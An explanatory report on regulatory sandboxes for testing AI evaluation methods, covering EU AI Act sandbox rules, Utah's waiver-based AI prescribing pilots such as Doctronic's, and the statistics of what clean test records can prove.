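# Regulatory sandboxes for testing AI evaluation methods, and how government and industry can run them together

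## What a regulatory sandbox is, and what it means to test an evaluation method

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a company tests a new product or method under a public authority's supervision, sometimes with relief from some of the rules that would normally apply. The idea comes from financial regulation. Governments now run such programmes for artificial intelligence too, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide one.

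Before an authority can decide whether an AI system is accurate or safe enough, someone has to measure it, and often there is no settled way to do so. An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring a property of an AI system, such as its error rate, robustness or explainability. Two methods can give very different numbers for the same system, so a sandbox could be used to test the evaluation method as well as the system. Sandboxes were developed to test systems, and it is an open question whether they also suit testing evaluation methods.

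### The sandbox and its neighbours

The name comes from programming, where a sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without affecting anything outside it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, borrowed the word for a proposal in November 2015 and opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016, so some accounts date the scheme to 2015 and others to 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a scheme with two six-month test periods a year, in which every firm had a case officer and had to submit a final report. The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. Its tools included rule waivers and letters ruling out enforcement action, but it most often used restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the volumes in the firm's test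 plan.

Regulatory sandboxes still have no agreed definition, and the main disagreement is about waivers, which are temporary, conditional releases from a legal rule. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators, describes a sandbox as typically involving a waiver or some other flexibility. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) requires the participation of a competent authority, but not an exemption. The Commission also asks for a genuine innovation, a controlled setting (often in the real world), a plan that the authority monitors, safeguards for safety and consumers, and an intention to learn about regulation.

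The Commission's wider definition fits AI better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* reports that participants in the French data protection authority's sandbox have received advice on automated decisions, data minimisation and bias. A definition based on waivers would be a poor fit for a sandbox that mainly gives advice. The same overview reports that cohorts often number four to twenty organisations, testing lasts from three months to two years, and the authority often compiles a report at the end, which it may or may not publish.

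The Commission separates the sandbox from several similar arrangements:

- A testbed is a dedicated environment for developing and testing technology. It yields technical evidence and doesn't need an authority.
- A living lab brings in citizens and end users as co-creators, and yields evidence about how people take up an innovation.
- A regulatory pilot project looks much like a sandbox, with supervision and sometimes exemptions, but the regulator fixes the exact scope of the trial in advance instead of leaving participants to propose it.

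These distinctions are less clear in practice, as the Commission acknowledges. A useful way to tell a sandbox apart is to check whether it involves an authority that can use the results in making or applying the law. Similarly, under EU rules on interoperability sandboxes, which public bodies set up jointly, a testbed or innovation lab is enough for a purely technical experiment.

Another classification, often attributed to the OECD, divides sandboxes into regulatory, operational and hybrid types. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* credits it to the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank. In a regulatory sandbox, innovators test under a regulator's supervision. An operational sandbox is a secure platform where several parties can use pooled data and other resources. Without an authority supervising the tests, it is a technical sandbox that also provides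 data. A hybrid sandbox combines the regulatory and operational types.

The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 31 national AI sandboxes, running or planned, in January 2025: 24 regulatory, two operational, and five hybrid or uncategorised. The split is rough, since the country list labels four sandboxes as operational and labels a Colombian data platform as regulatory, although the main text treats it as operational.

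### Product, method and rule

Suppose a company has built a medical chatbot. People describe their symptoms, and it advises them how soon to see a doctor. A sandbox could test any of three things.

The first is the product. Testers describe a set of emergencies to the chatbot and count how often it recommends care less urgent than the emergency department, an error doctors call under-triage. They assume the counting procedure is sound and use the result to decide whether the chatbot passes.

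To test an evaluation method, participants in the sandbox keep the chatbot fixed and vary how they word the test cases, what form of answer they allow, and who scores the answers. They then pass or fail the evaluation procedure rather than the chatbot.

Finally, a sandbox can test the rule itself. For example, if a law required a doctor to approve every piece of advice before the patient sees it, the authority could lift that requirement for minor complaints for three months and compare the outcomes. The OECD toolkit calls this a "regulator-driven" sandbox, in which the regulator tests an alternative rule or enforcement regime against the current one. However, the toolkit treats sandboxes prompted by a company as the standard case, so what is tested is usually a product.

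Some existing sandboxes explicitly include evaluation methods in what they test. In the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025), financial firms work with the regulator's technical staff on AI systems in live markets. The programme's stated scope includes "output-driven validation" (roughly, judging a system by its outputs) and other ways of evaluating a system's effects. Respondents to the earlier consultation told the FCA that the scheme could build a shared technical understanding of model metrics. The UK's AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, is another example.

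It's easy to think you are testing the product when you are mostly testing the method. In early 2026 a study in *Nature Medicine* by Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure rests on four written cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 variants, with 33 of the 64 answers falling short. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the reference versions of those four cases to six leading large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained to predict text. They kept the clinical facts constant and changed the format:

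| How the case was put and answered | Measured under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer as a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| The same patient-style message, answer as a single letter | 21% |

In the prose condition, every "miss" was advice to be seen the same day. The scorers recorded this as "within 24–48 hours" because the next more urgent option on the scale was "emergency department now". Across all 60 cases, three-fifths of the prose answers were conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if glucose is above a certain level.

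The replication didn't test ChatGPT Health, so this result doesn't clear it. It also doesn't prove that the advice was equally good in every format, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and some of the advice itself may have changed. But a regulator who saw only the 17% figure would have judged the same six models very differently from one who saw only the 50% figure.

### What makes a method good

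A method is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a low score as a lack of diligence has gone beyond the evidence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. Accuracy alone can't establish validity, because an accurate prediction can still be misinterpreted.

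With the chatbot, the doubtful step is drawing a conclusion about patient safety from a letter on a four-point scale. The answer key is also open to doubt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to review 15 contested answers, and the advice the doctor thought right fell within the key's accepted range on only six. The review used one doctor and a deliberately hard sample, but it suggests that some of the measured error was disagreement among clinicians.

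Weak validity is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks (standard test sets). Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Reliability means that repeated runs give similar results, and so do different raters. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) likewise distinguishes reliability, which is consistency under similar inputs and conditions, from validity, which is whether the measure captures its target. In the triage study, two LLM judges (language models that score another system's output) disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style prose answers. On 24 answers that the researchers had picked to include many hard ones, the judges agreed on only 13. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a benchmark result is incomplete without figures for agreement between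 raters, and the triage results are a good reason to include them.

High reliability doesn't show that a judge's scores are correct. A judge that always classifies "get seen today" as "within 24–48 hours" is perfectly consistent but wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports on an AI judge that scored treatment plans for nineteen rheumatology cases twice. The two runs matched well, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 on its two scales, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the judge rated the experts' plans higher than the AI's on one scale and equal or lower on the other, and it remained unclear what the scores measured.

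The last property is transfer, which means that results should hold outside the test. Mukundan and colleagues treat this as part of validity, calling it external validity, but it deserves separate attention because a sandbox with real users can check it directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave ten medical scenarios to three LLMs, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then they randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through the scenarios with one of those models or with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the control group.

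Part of the trouble was that users left out necessary facts, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Cheaper tests without human users missed the problem. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients (LLMs playing users) did better than human users, and their results only weakly predicted the human results. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages may well be out of date. The warning about exam questions and simulated patients depends less on the models' age, but only repeating the study with current models would show how large the gap still is.

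### How much a clean result proves

Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in the 2025 review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The most useful statistical rule for safety testing is short and applies when a test finds no errors.

Let p be the chatbot's true error rate on emergencies. It handles a single case correctly with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n of them is

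(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the error rate p is the value at which n cases would produce zero errors only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

Suppose the chatbot handles 60 emergencies without a mistake. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is then about 3/60, or 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). A chatbot that mishandles one emergency in fifty would still handle all 60 correctly about 30% of the time, since 0.98^60 ≈ 0.30. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

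The 3/n shortcut assumes that the answers are independent. If all 64 answers in the *Nature Medicine* study had been correct, 3/64 would suggest an error rate below 5%. But those answers came from four underlying cases. If the chatbot always gets the variants of a case all right or all wrong, n is effectively 4, and the exact bound is 53%. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases.) The right figure lies somewhere in between, depending on how differently the chatbot treats the variants.

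What a perfect score can prove about a product also depends on the quality of the evaluation method. If the judge notices only half of the real errors, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p/2)^n, and the bound doubles to 6/n. Sixty clean cases then rule out only error rates above about 10%.

### What each side lacks

The company has the chatbot, so it can run it thousands of times. It also holds the logs of real conversations, which are the most likely place to find 3,000 realistic emergencies. Authorities would struggle to match this. *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) starts from the premise that regulators and legislators structurally lack knowledge about emerging technology and its direction. The OECD adds that regulators often lack the technical and project-management skills to supervise complex AI systems.

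The company does not know the legal standard. It can measure an under-triage rate of 2%, but it cannot learn from that measurement whether the law tolerates 2%. The European Commission notes that innovators may struggle to work out whether and how existing requirements apply to them. The company also has an obvious interest in favouring the answer format that makes its product look best.

An authority also sees failures across many firms, while a company mostly sees its own. After two rounds of its sandbox, the FCA could list problems that recurred when firms used digital currencies to send money abroad, such as volatile prices and uncertain execution times. In many of those tests, it required the firms to guarantee refunds for lost funds.

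This wider view may matter even more for evaluation methods, because a flaw in a method can show up on some systems and not others. In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a single asthma case 25 times per model in each answer format. All five models recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in prose. When they had to pick a letter, two of Anthropic's Claude models still recommended it all 25 times, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so four times and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A company that tested only a chatbot built on one of these Claude models would have concluded from this case that the answer format made no difference.

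## Testing under supervision in the European Union

The EU's rules for testing AI systems under supervision are in Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act. Articles 57 and 58 establish the sandboxes, Article 59 covers personal data used in them, and Articles 60 and 61 cover tests on real users outside them. In July 2026 the EU amended parts of these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so older commentary often quotes dates and wording that no longer apply.

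### Entry and the sandbox plan

Entry is voluntary. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* opens sandboxes to any provider or prospective provider that meets the selection criteria. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and a prospective provider is one that hasn't yet done so. The authority has three months to decide on an application. Small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge unless their project causes exceptional costs.

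Applicants need an AI system, so a university laboratory that has a better way to test medical chatbots but no chatbot of its own can't apply alone. It would have to join a provider's application as a partner, which Article 58 allows. If its method relies on an LLM judge, the laboratory could argue that the judge is an AI system and apply as the judge's prospective provider, but an authority might fairly ask whether the laboratory intends to put the judge on the market.

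Once admitted, the company agrees a sandbox plan with the competent authority, the public body that runs the sandbox. The Act defines the plan as a document covering the "objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements" of the work. The European Commission had to write the detailed rules in an implementing regulation. It published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian summary by Europalov that reproduces the final recitals (the explanatory preamble).

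The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) listed seven things that a plan must contain where they apply, including an end date, the legal requirements under examination and a procedure for handling serious incidents. The list doesn't include the evaluation method. A plan for the medical chatbot could therefore have met the draft's requirements without specifying whether the chatbot answers in prose or picks a letter, a choice that strongly affected measured under-triage in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. An authority that wants the method in the plan can still cite the word "methodology" in the Act's definition.

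During the tests, the authority has to guide and supervise the company. Under the current wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, this includes explaining what the regulator expects and how the company can meet its obligations. The explanation gives the company the legal standard, which it can't learn from its own tests. Supervision also covers whether the company's measures against risks work, which is hard to judge without a sound evaluation method.

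Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during testing must be mitigated. If it can't be mitigated effectively, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the company's participation. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. The Commission's draft also let authorities suspend a project when a participant broke the terms of its plan or gave reasons for wanting to stop.

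### Tests on real users

A sandbox may include real-world testing, which means testing with actual users or in actual workplaces before a system is on the market. An authority could use this to check whether a medical chatbot with good test results still performs well when patients leave out many of their symptoms.

The titles of the Act's Article 60 and Article 61, which covers informed consent, limit both articles to testing outside sandboxes. Mishcon de Reya's *Chapter 6 Measures in Support of Innovation* gives both in full. Under the version adopted in 2024, a test outside a sandbox can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent freely and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

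Under Article 58(4), the authority must agree the terms of a sandbox test with the participants, especially the safeguards. Under Article 57, the sandbox plan must include the real-world testing plan from Articles 60 and 60a "where applicable". (Article 60a is new. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the Omnibus provisions that extend real-world testing and sandbox access have applied since 2 August 2026.) So the form of consent in a sandbox depends largely on what the authority puts in the plan, and on other laws, such as those on medical research and data protection. According to the final recitals reproduced by Europalov, sandbox tests do not affect other EU and national law on real-world testing.

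For the chatbot, an authority would be wise to copy Article 61 into the plan, so that patients' rights are at least as strong in a supervised test as in an unsupervised one.

### What the Act relaxes

The Act's wording gives little support to some writers' claim that EU sandboxes allow derogations, which are exemptions from the Act's requirements. Nothing in Article 57 or 58 empowers an authority to waive a requirement for a participant, and Article 57(11) leaves authorities' supervisory and corrective powers intact. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) likewise presents official oversight as a means of ensuring compliance with the Act and other applicable law.

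Three provisions come closer to an exemption.

The weakest is in Article 57(11), which tells authorities to use their discretionary powers to support innovation when they apply the law to a sandbox project, but only "within the limits of the relevant law". This discretion matters where the law is vague. Article 15 of the Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. An authority could reasonably accept 2% under-triage, measured in a particular way, as appropriate for a particular chatbot, but it couldn't waive the accuracy requirement.

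Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, authorities can't impose administrative fines on a sandbox participant for infringing the Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The conduct remains an infringement, and the authority can still order the company to fix it. This protection covers fines under other laws only if the authority responsible for those laws was actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. A company that leaves the data protection authority out of its project could still face a data protection fine.

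The drafting is also odd, because the sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", while the condition for avoiding fines mentions only prospective providers. Most participants will be prospective providers, since sandboxes are for systems that aren't yet on the market. But the draft implementing regulation also admitted systems already on sale if they were due for substantial modification. On a literal reading, the provider of such a system couldn't be sure of protection from fines.

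The ordinary rules on liability for damage still apply in a sandbox. If the chatbot tells a user in a sandbox test to see a doctor tomorrow when she needs an ambulance, and she suffers lasting harm, she can claim compensation even when the company followed its plan exactly.

Protecting companies from fines but not from damages claims has mixed effects on the testing of evaluation methods. Testers need records of a system's failures to find out whether a method catches errors. Protection from fines gives the company one less reason to hide those failures, but the threat of damages claims still discourages disclosure. If the authority recommended a flawed test, a company that used it in good faith avoids the fine, while users bear the risk of whatever the test missed.

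The clearest relaxation is in Article 59, and it concerns data protection rather than the Act's requirements for AI systems. It allows a participant to reuse personal data, lawfully collected for another purpose, to develop and test certain AI systems in the public interest. In the version adopted in 2024, public health is among the qualifying fields, so a company might be able to use logs of real medical conversations. The company has to show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and it has to process the data in an isolated environment, which is a technical sandbox inside the regulatory one. It must also delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out. This makes it hard to build a lasting benchmark, because a test set made from real conversations could be kept after the sandbox ends only if someone had properly anonymised it.

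Most other systems fall outside the scope of Article 59, so participants testing them still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, stressed this requirement in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026). It asked the Commission to state the requirement in a recital, to avoid uncertainty and differences between countries. None of the 26 recitals in the final regulation does so, though the obligation exists anyway.

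Timing also makes sandboxes look more permissive than they are. Article 2(8) already leaves most testing before market entry outside the Act, though not real-world testing, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a participant can ignore many of the high-risk requirements without an exemption.

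### A legal basis for improving evaluation methods

Article 58(2)(i) matters most for evaluation methods. It requires the Commission's implementing rules to ensure that sandboxes "facilitate" work on tools for testing, benchmarking and explaining properties of AI systems such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also covers measures to reduce risks to fundamental rights and society.

This gives an authority a lawful reason to use sandbox time for evaluation methods as well as products. For the chatbot, the authority could propose testing the same emergencies in several answer formats and having doctors check the LLM judge's scores. If the company saw little benefit for its own product, the authority could reply that sandboxes exist partly to develop such tests.

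However, the provision is addressed to the Commission and uses the verb "facilitate", so it does not oblige participants to test an evaluation method or authorities to produce one. An authority's leverage comes from the sandbox plan, which needs its agreement. It can reject a plan that relies on a single answer format.

Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, working with bodies such as metrology institutes. Article 58(2)(i) adds a place to try such methods on a real product under an authority's supervision. Article 58(2)(f) helps too by calling for sandboxes to involve standards organisations, research laboratories, individual researchers and notified bodies (the organisations that carry out conformity assessments).

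The Commission's draft made the provision more concrete. Authorities would have to publish benchmarks and testing tools developed in sandboxes if the tools had "proven relevance for compliance" with the Act and publication did not infringe intellectual property rights. The draft set no standard for validity or reliability, so a benchmark could be relevant to the accuracy requirement and still measure accuracy badly. The intellectual property condition could keep a good test private if the company that built it owns the rights. Developers can also train their systems on a published test set, which makes high scores less meaningful.

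According to the final recitals, authorities judging whether a proposed project is innovative may count novel measures for complying with the law, as well as novelty in the AI technology itself. A fairly ordinary chatbot with an unusually careful testing programme might therefore qualify. The recitals also encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or direct participants to it, and they list the lack of a testing environment among the practical problems that can justify a place in a sandbox.

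The EDPS had suggested going further, with sandboxes organised around technologies as well as economic sectors. It argued that lessons about how LLMs hallucinate (produce plausible output that is false or unsupported) apply across sectors, and that regulators running a purely sectoral sandbox might notice the symptoms of a problem but miss its cause. This argument is strong for evaluation methods, because a hospital and a bank may both use LLM judges, and a judge that misreads conditional advice could mislead both. The final recitals mention sector-specific sandboxes several times and never mention technology-specific ones, but nothing in them prevents an authority from choosing several LLM projects and comparing their results.

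### Late rules and few working sandboxes

Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, cites delays in technical standards and national preparations as reasons for changing the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

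The missing standards make the sandboxes more important for evaluation. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Authorities opening a sandbox now will often have no finished standard for measuring accuracy or robustness.

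According to the final recitals, leaving a sandbox doesn't mean that a system is approved for sale or presumed to conform to the Act. The authority's exit report can speed up a conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, but can't replace it.

The best figures on how many sandboxes exist are old. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. At that time, only Spain had a working sandbox under the Act. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. (These figures add up to 26, although the EU has 27 members.) More may well have opened since, but the one-year extension suggests that many governments were not ready for the original deadline.

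Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and in December that year the Spanish authority published guidelines drawing on the experience. Testing 12 systems can expose unclear rules and impractical tests, but 12 is too few to establish how well an evaluation method works across different kinds of AI, especially if each project uses a different method. Marcelin warns that national authorities may have very unequal resources and that companies may look for the most lenient sandbox.

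Joint sandboxes could ease the shortage of resources. A country can meet its obligation by setting one up with other member states or by joining an existing one, provided its companies get an equivalent level of coverage. Joint sandboxes could also help in testing evaluation methods, because several authorities could run the same test on more systems than any of them would see alone.

The Omnibus also added Article 57(3a), which allows but doesn't require the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). These include many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models. Smaller companies get priority access. The adopted article sets no start date, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on the original proposal, gave 2028 as the expected start. The sandbox could be a good place to study evaluation methods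 for LLMs, because the participant would often control both the model and the product built on it.

### The Council Recommendation on sandboxes in general

The EU has also been working on sandboxes outside AI. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, alongside a separate bill, the European Innovation Act. According to 1848's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal, the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment.

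A Council Recommendation doesn't bind member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as more than administrative coordination and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal's direct effect on AI sandboxes is likely to be small, since Europalov describes it as a framework for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover.

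Member states agreed on the Recommendation in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), which cited a Council statement in its 4 December report. The Council said that temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply within a sandbox. This describes sandboxes in general and doesn't give authorities under the AI Act the power to grant such exemptions, which Articles 57 and 58 leave out. Readers could easily mistake it for a description of the AI Act and conclude that the Act allows derogations.

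Under the agreed text, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text also contains guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages joint guidance on evaluating the sandboxes themselves. An authority could use the joint guidance to assess whether its sandbox helped companies or improved the law, but it would still need a separate test to learn whether an LLM judge scores medical advice correctly.

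## Testing under a waiver: Utah, the SANDBOX Act and the UK's AI Growth Lab

Regulators in the US state of Utah can lift a rule for a sandbox participant, which authorities under the EU's AI Act can't do. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to negotiate waivers with individual companies, and some of those companies now run AI systems that prescribe medicines. The published results so far come mainly from one company, Doctronic, whose own physicians did the checking.

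### How a company gets a waiver

A company begins by explaining what its product does, which Utah rule blocks it and who would use it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic, for example, wanted its AI system to renew prescriptions, but Utah reserves that decision for licensed professionals, and software can't hold a licence.

Outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board then review medical proposals, and most applicants revise their plans several times. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the applicant also supplies a demonstration version for officials to test and red-team (attack deliberately to find weaknesses). If the product uses generative AI, the applicant hands over its own red-teaming test cases so officials can see what the company chose to test.

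The office can grant a waiver only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs, which in this case was the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The division agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for AI renewals, or against a physician who relies on the system as the named prescriber. In return, Doctronic must follow its safety protocol and keep to a formulary, a list of permitted medicines. Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply in full, and injured patients can still sue. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a Utah waiver also gives no protection under federal law or the laws of other states.

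Doctronic must report to the office every month how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and which complaints and harmful outcomes it has learned of.

The first term lasts 12 months, so Doctronic's was set to end in October 2026. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to a year, while the office's current guidance allows two. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the old rule then applies. Only the Legislature, or the agency through its own rulemaking, can change the rule for everyone. The office reports its findings to the Legislature each year. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the office's early work on mental health with producing a 2025 law on mental health chatbots.

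Some agreements give much less relief. ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers, got 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy requiring a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions another early agreement, with Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions. The office has since added Legion Health and August AI for prescription renewals, Expect Fitness for physical therapy and Nolla Health for acne.

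### Oversight that loosens in stages

Doctronic's system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It has to pass complicated cases to a physician.

Under the signed protocol, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

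The office later tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next step, and the office still has to approve the move. This improves the test, because under the original terms blood thinners could have left advance review after 250 renewals of allergy tablets alone. The formulary has nine classes of medicine, so if the groups match those classes, moving all of them to the next step would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

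Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its system can issue new prescriptions for mild acne, though only for creams and other topical treatments. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages for such pilots. In the first stage, two independent physicians approve each prescription, and the company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must block the prescription. In the second, physicians review prescriptions once a week, after they are issued. The third requires only a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus a review of every reported harm or clinical disagreement.

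### What a clean record would rule out

The table applies the formula for a clean record, (1 − p)^n, to Doctronic's original numbers. The office's guidance gives no exact number of cases for Nolla, so the table also includes two assumed totals, 100 and 500.

| Cases reviewed | Where the number comes from | Chance that a 1% error rate goes unseen | Chance that a 0.1% error rate goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
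| 100 | Assumed for illustration | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | Doctronic, end of advance review | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | Assumed for illustration | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of full review | under 0.001% | 29% |

So a review of 100 cases could easily miss a 1% error rate, but a review of 500 would almost certainly expose it. Even Doctronic's 1,250 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. That rate might be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but it is harder to accept for a blood thinner.

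These figures assume that the reviewing physicians catch every error. If they catch half and the true error rate is 1%, they have about a 61% chance of finding no errors in 100 cases and about an 8% chance of finding none in 500.

The 95% agreement threshold is also weaker than it looks. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%, at the same 95% confidence level.

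"No missed hard stops" has a different weakness, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop test it. Suppose 2% of the people who use the acne service are pregnant. The first 100 patients would then include about two pregnant women, and a system that blocked both prescriptions could still miss up to 78% of such cases. Even after 500 patients and ten correct blocks, the miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Testers can invent a few hundred pregnant patients and run them through the system in an afternoon, which is faster than waiting for more real ones. The office says that independent auditors stress-test the guardrails of its pilots.

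Sampling takes longer to reveal errors. Suppose Doctronic's system issues 1,000 renewals a month in its last stage, and ten contain a serious error. If reviewers read a 5% sample, each error has a 95% chance of going unread, so they miss all ten in about 60% of months (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). After six months, the chance that they have seen none of the 60 errors falls below 5%, but by then dozens of patients may have received a bad renewal.

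### The first results

The office posted a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* about three months after the January 2026 launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, though the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence on benefits.

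Results for the first five months followed in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

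A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

The gap between 91% and 97% comes entirely from the scoring rule. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If a second physician had also reviewed the undisputed cases and both had needed to agree, the score could not have exceeded 91%. The office describes a 95% threshold for new-prescription pilots, which the same data would meet under the first rule but not the second. Doctronic's protocol lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark or rule for counting second opinions.

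The sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it had contained 250 requests, the system would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 3% that neither physician approved would be about five patients. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the office has started an independent review.

More reviews by the same method wouldn't correct for gaps in the information the AI gathered, because the physicians judged each renewal on that information. If a patient forgot to mention dizziness and the system never asked, the physician would approve the same mistake and the agreement rate would go up. Bean, Payne and colleagues found this kind of omission in about half of the chatbot conversations they read closely. A medical record from another source could expose some of these gaps, and in May 2026 the office examined whether to make access to such records a condition of the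 pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

Doctors' organisations have made a related objection. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently.

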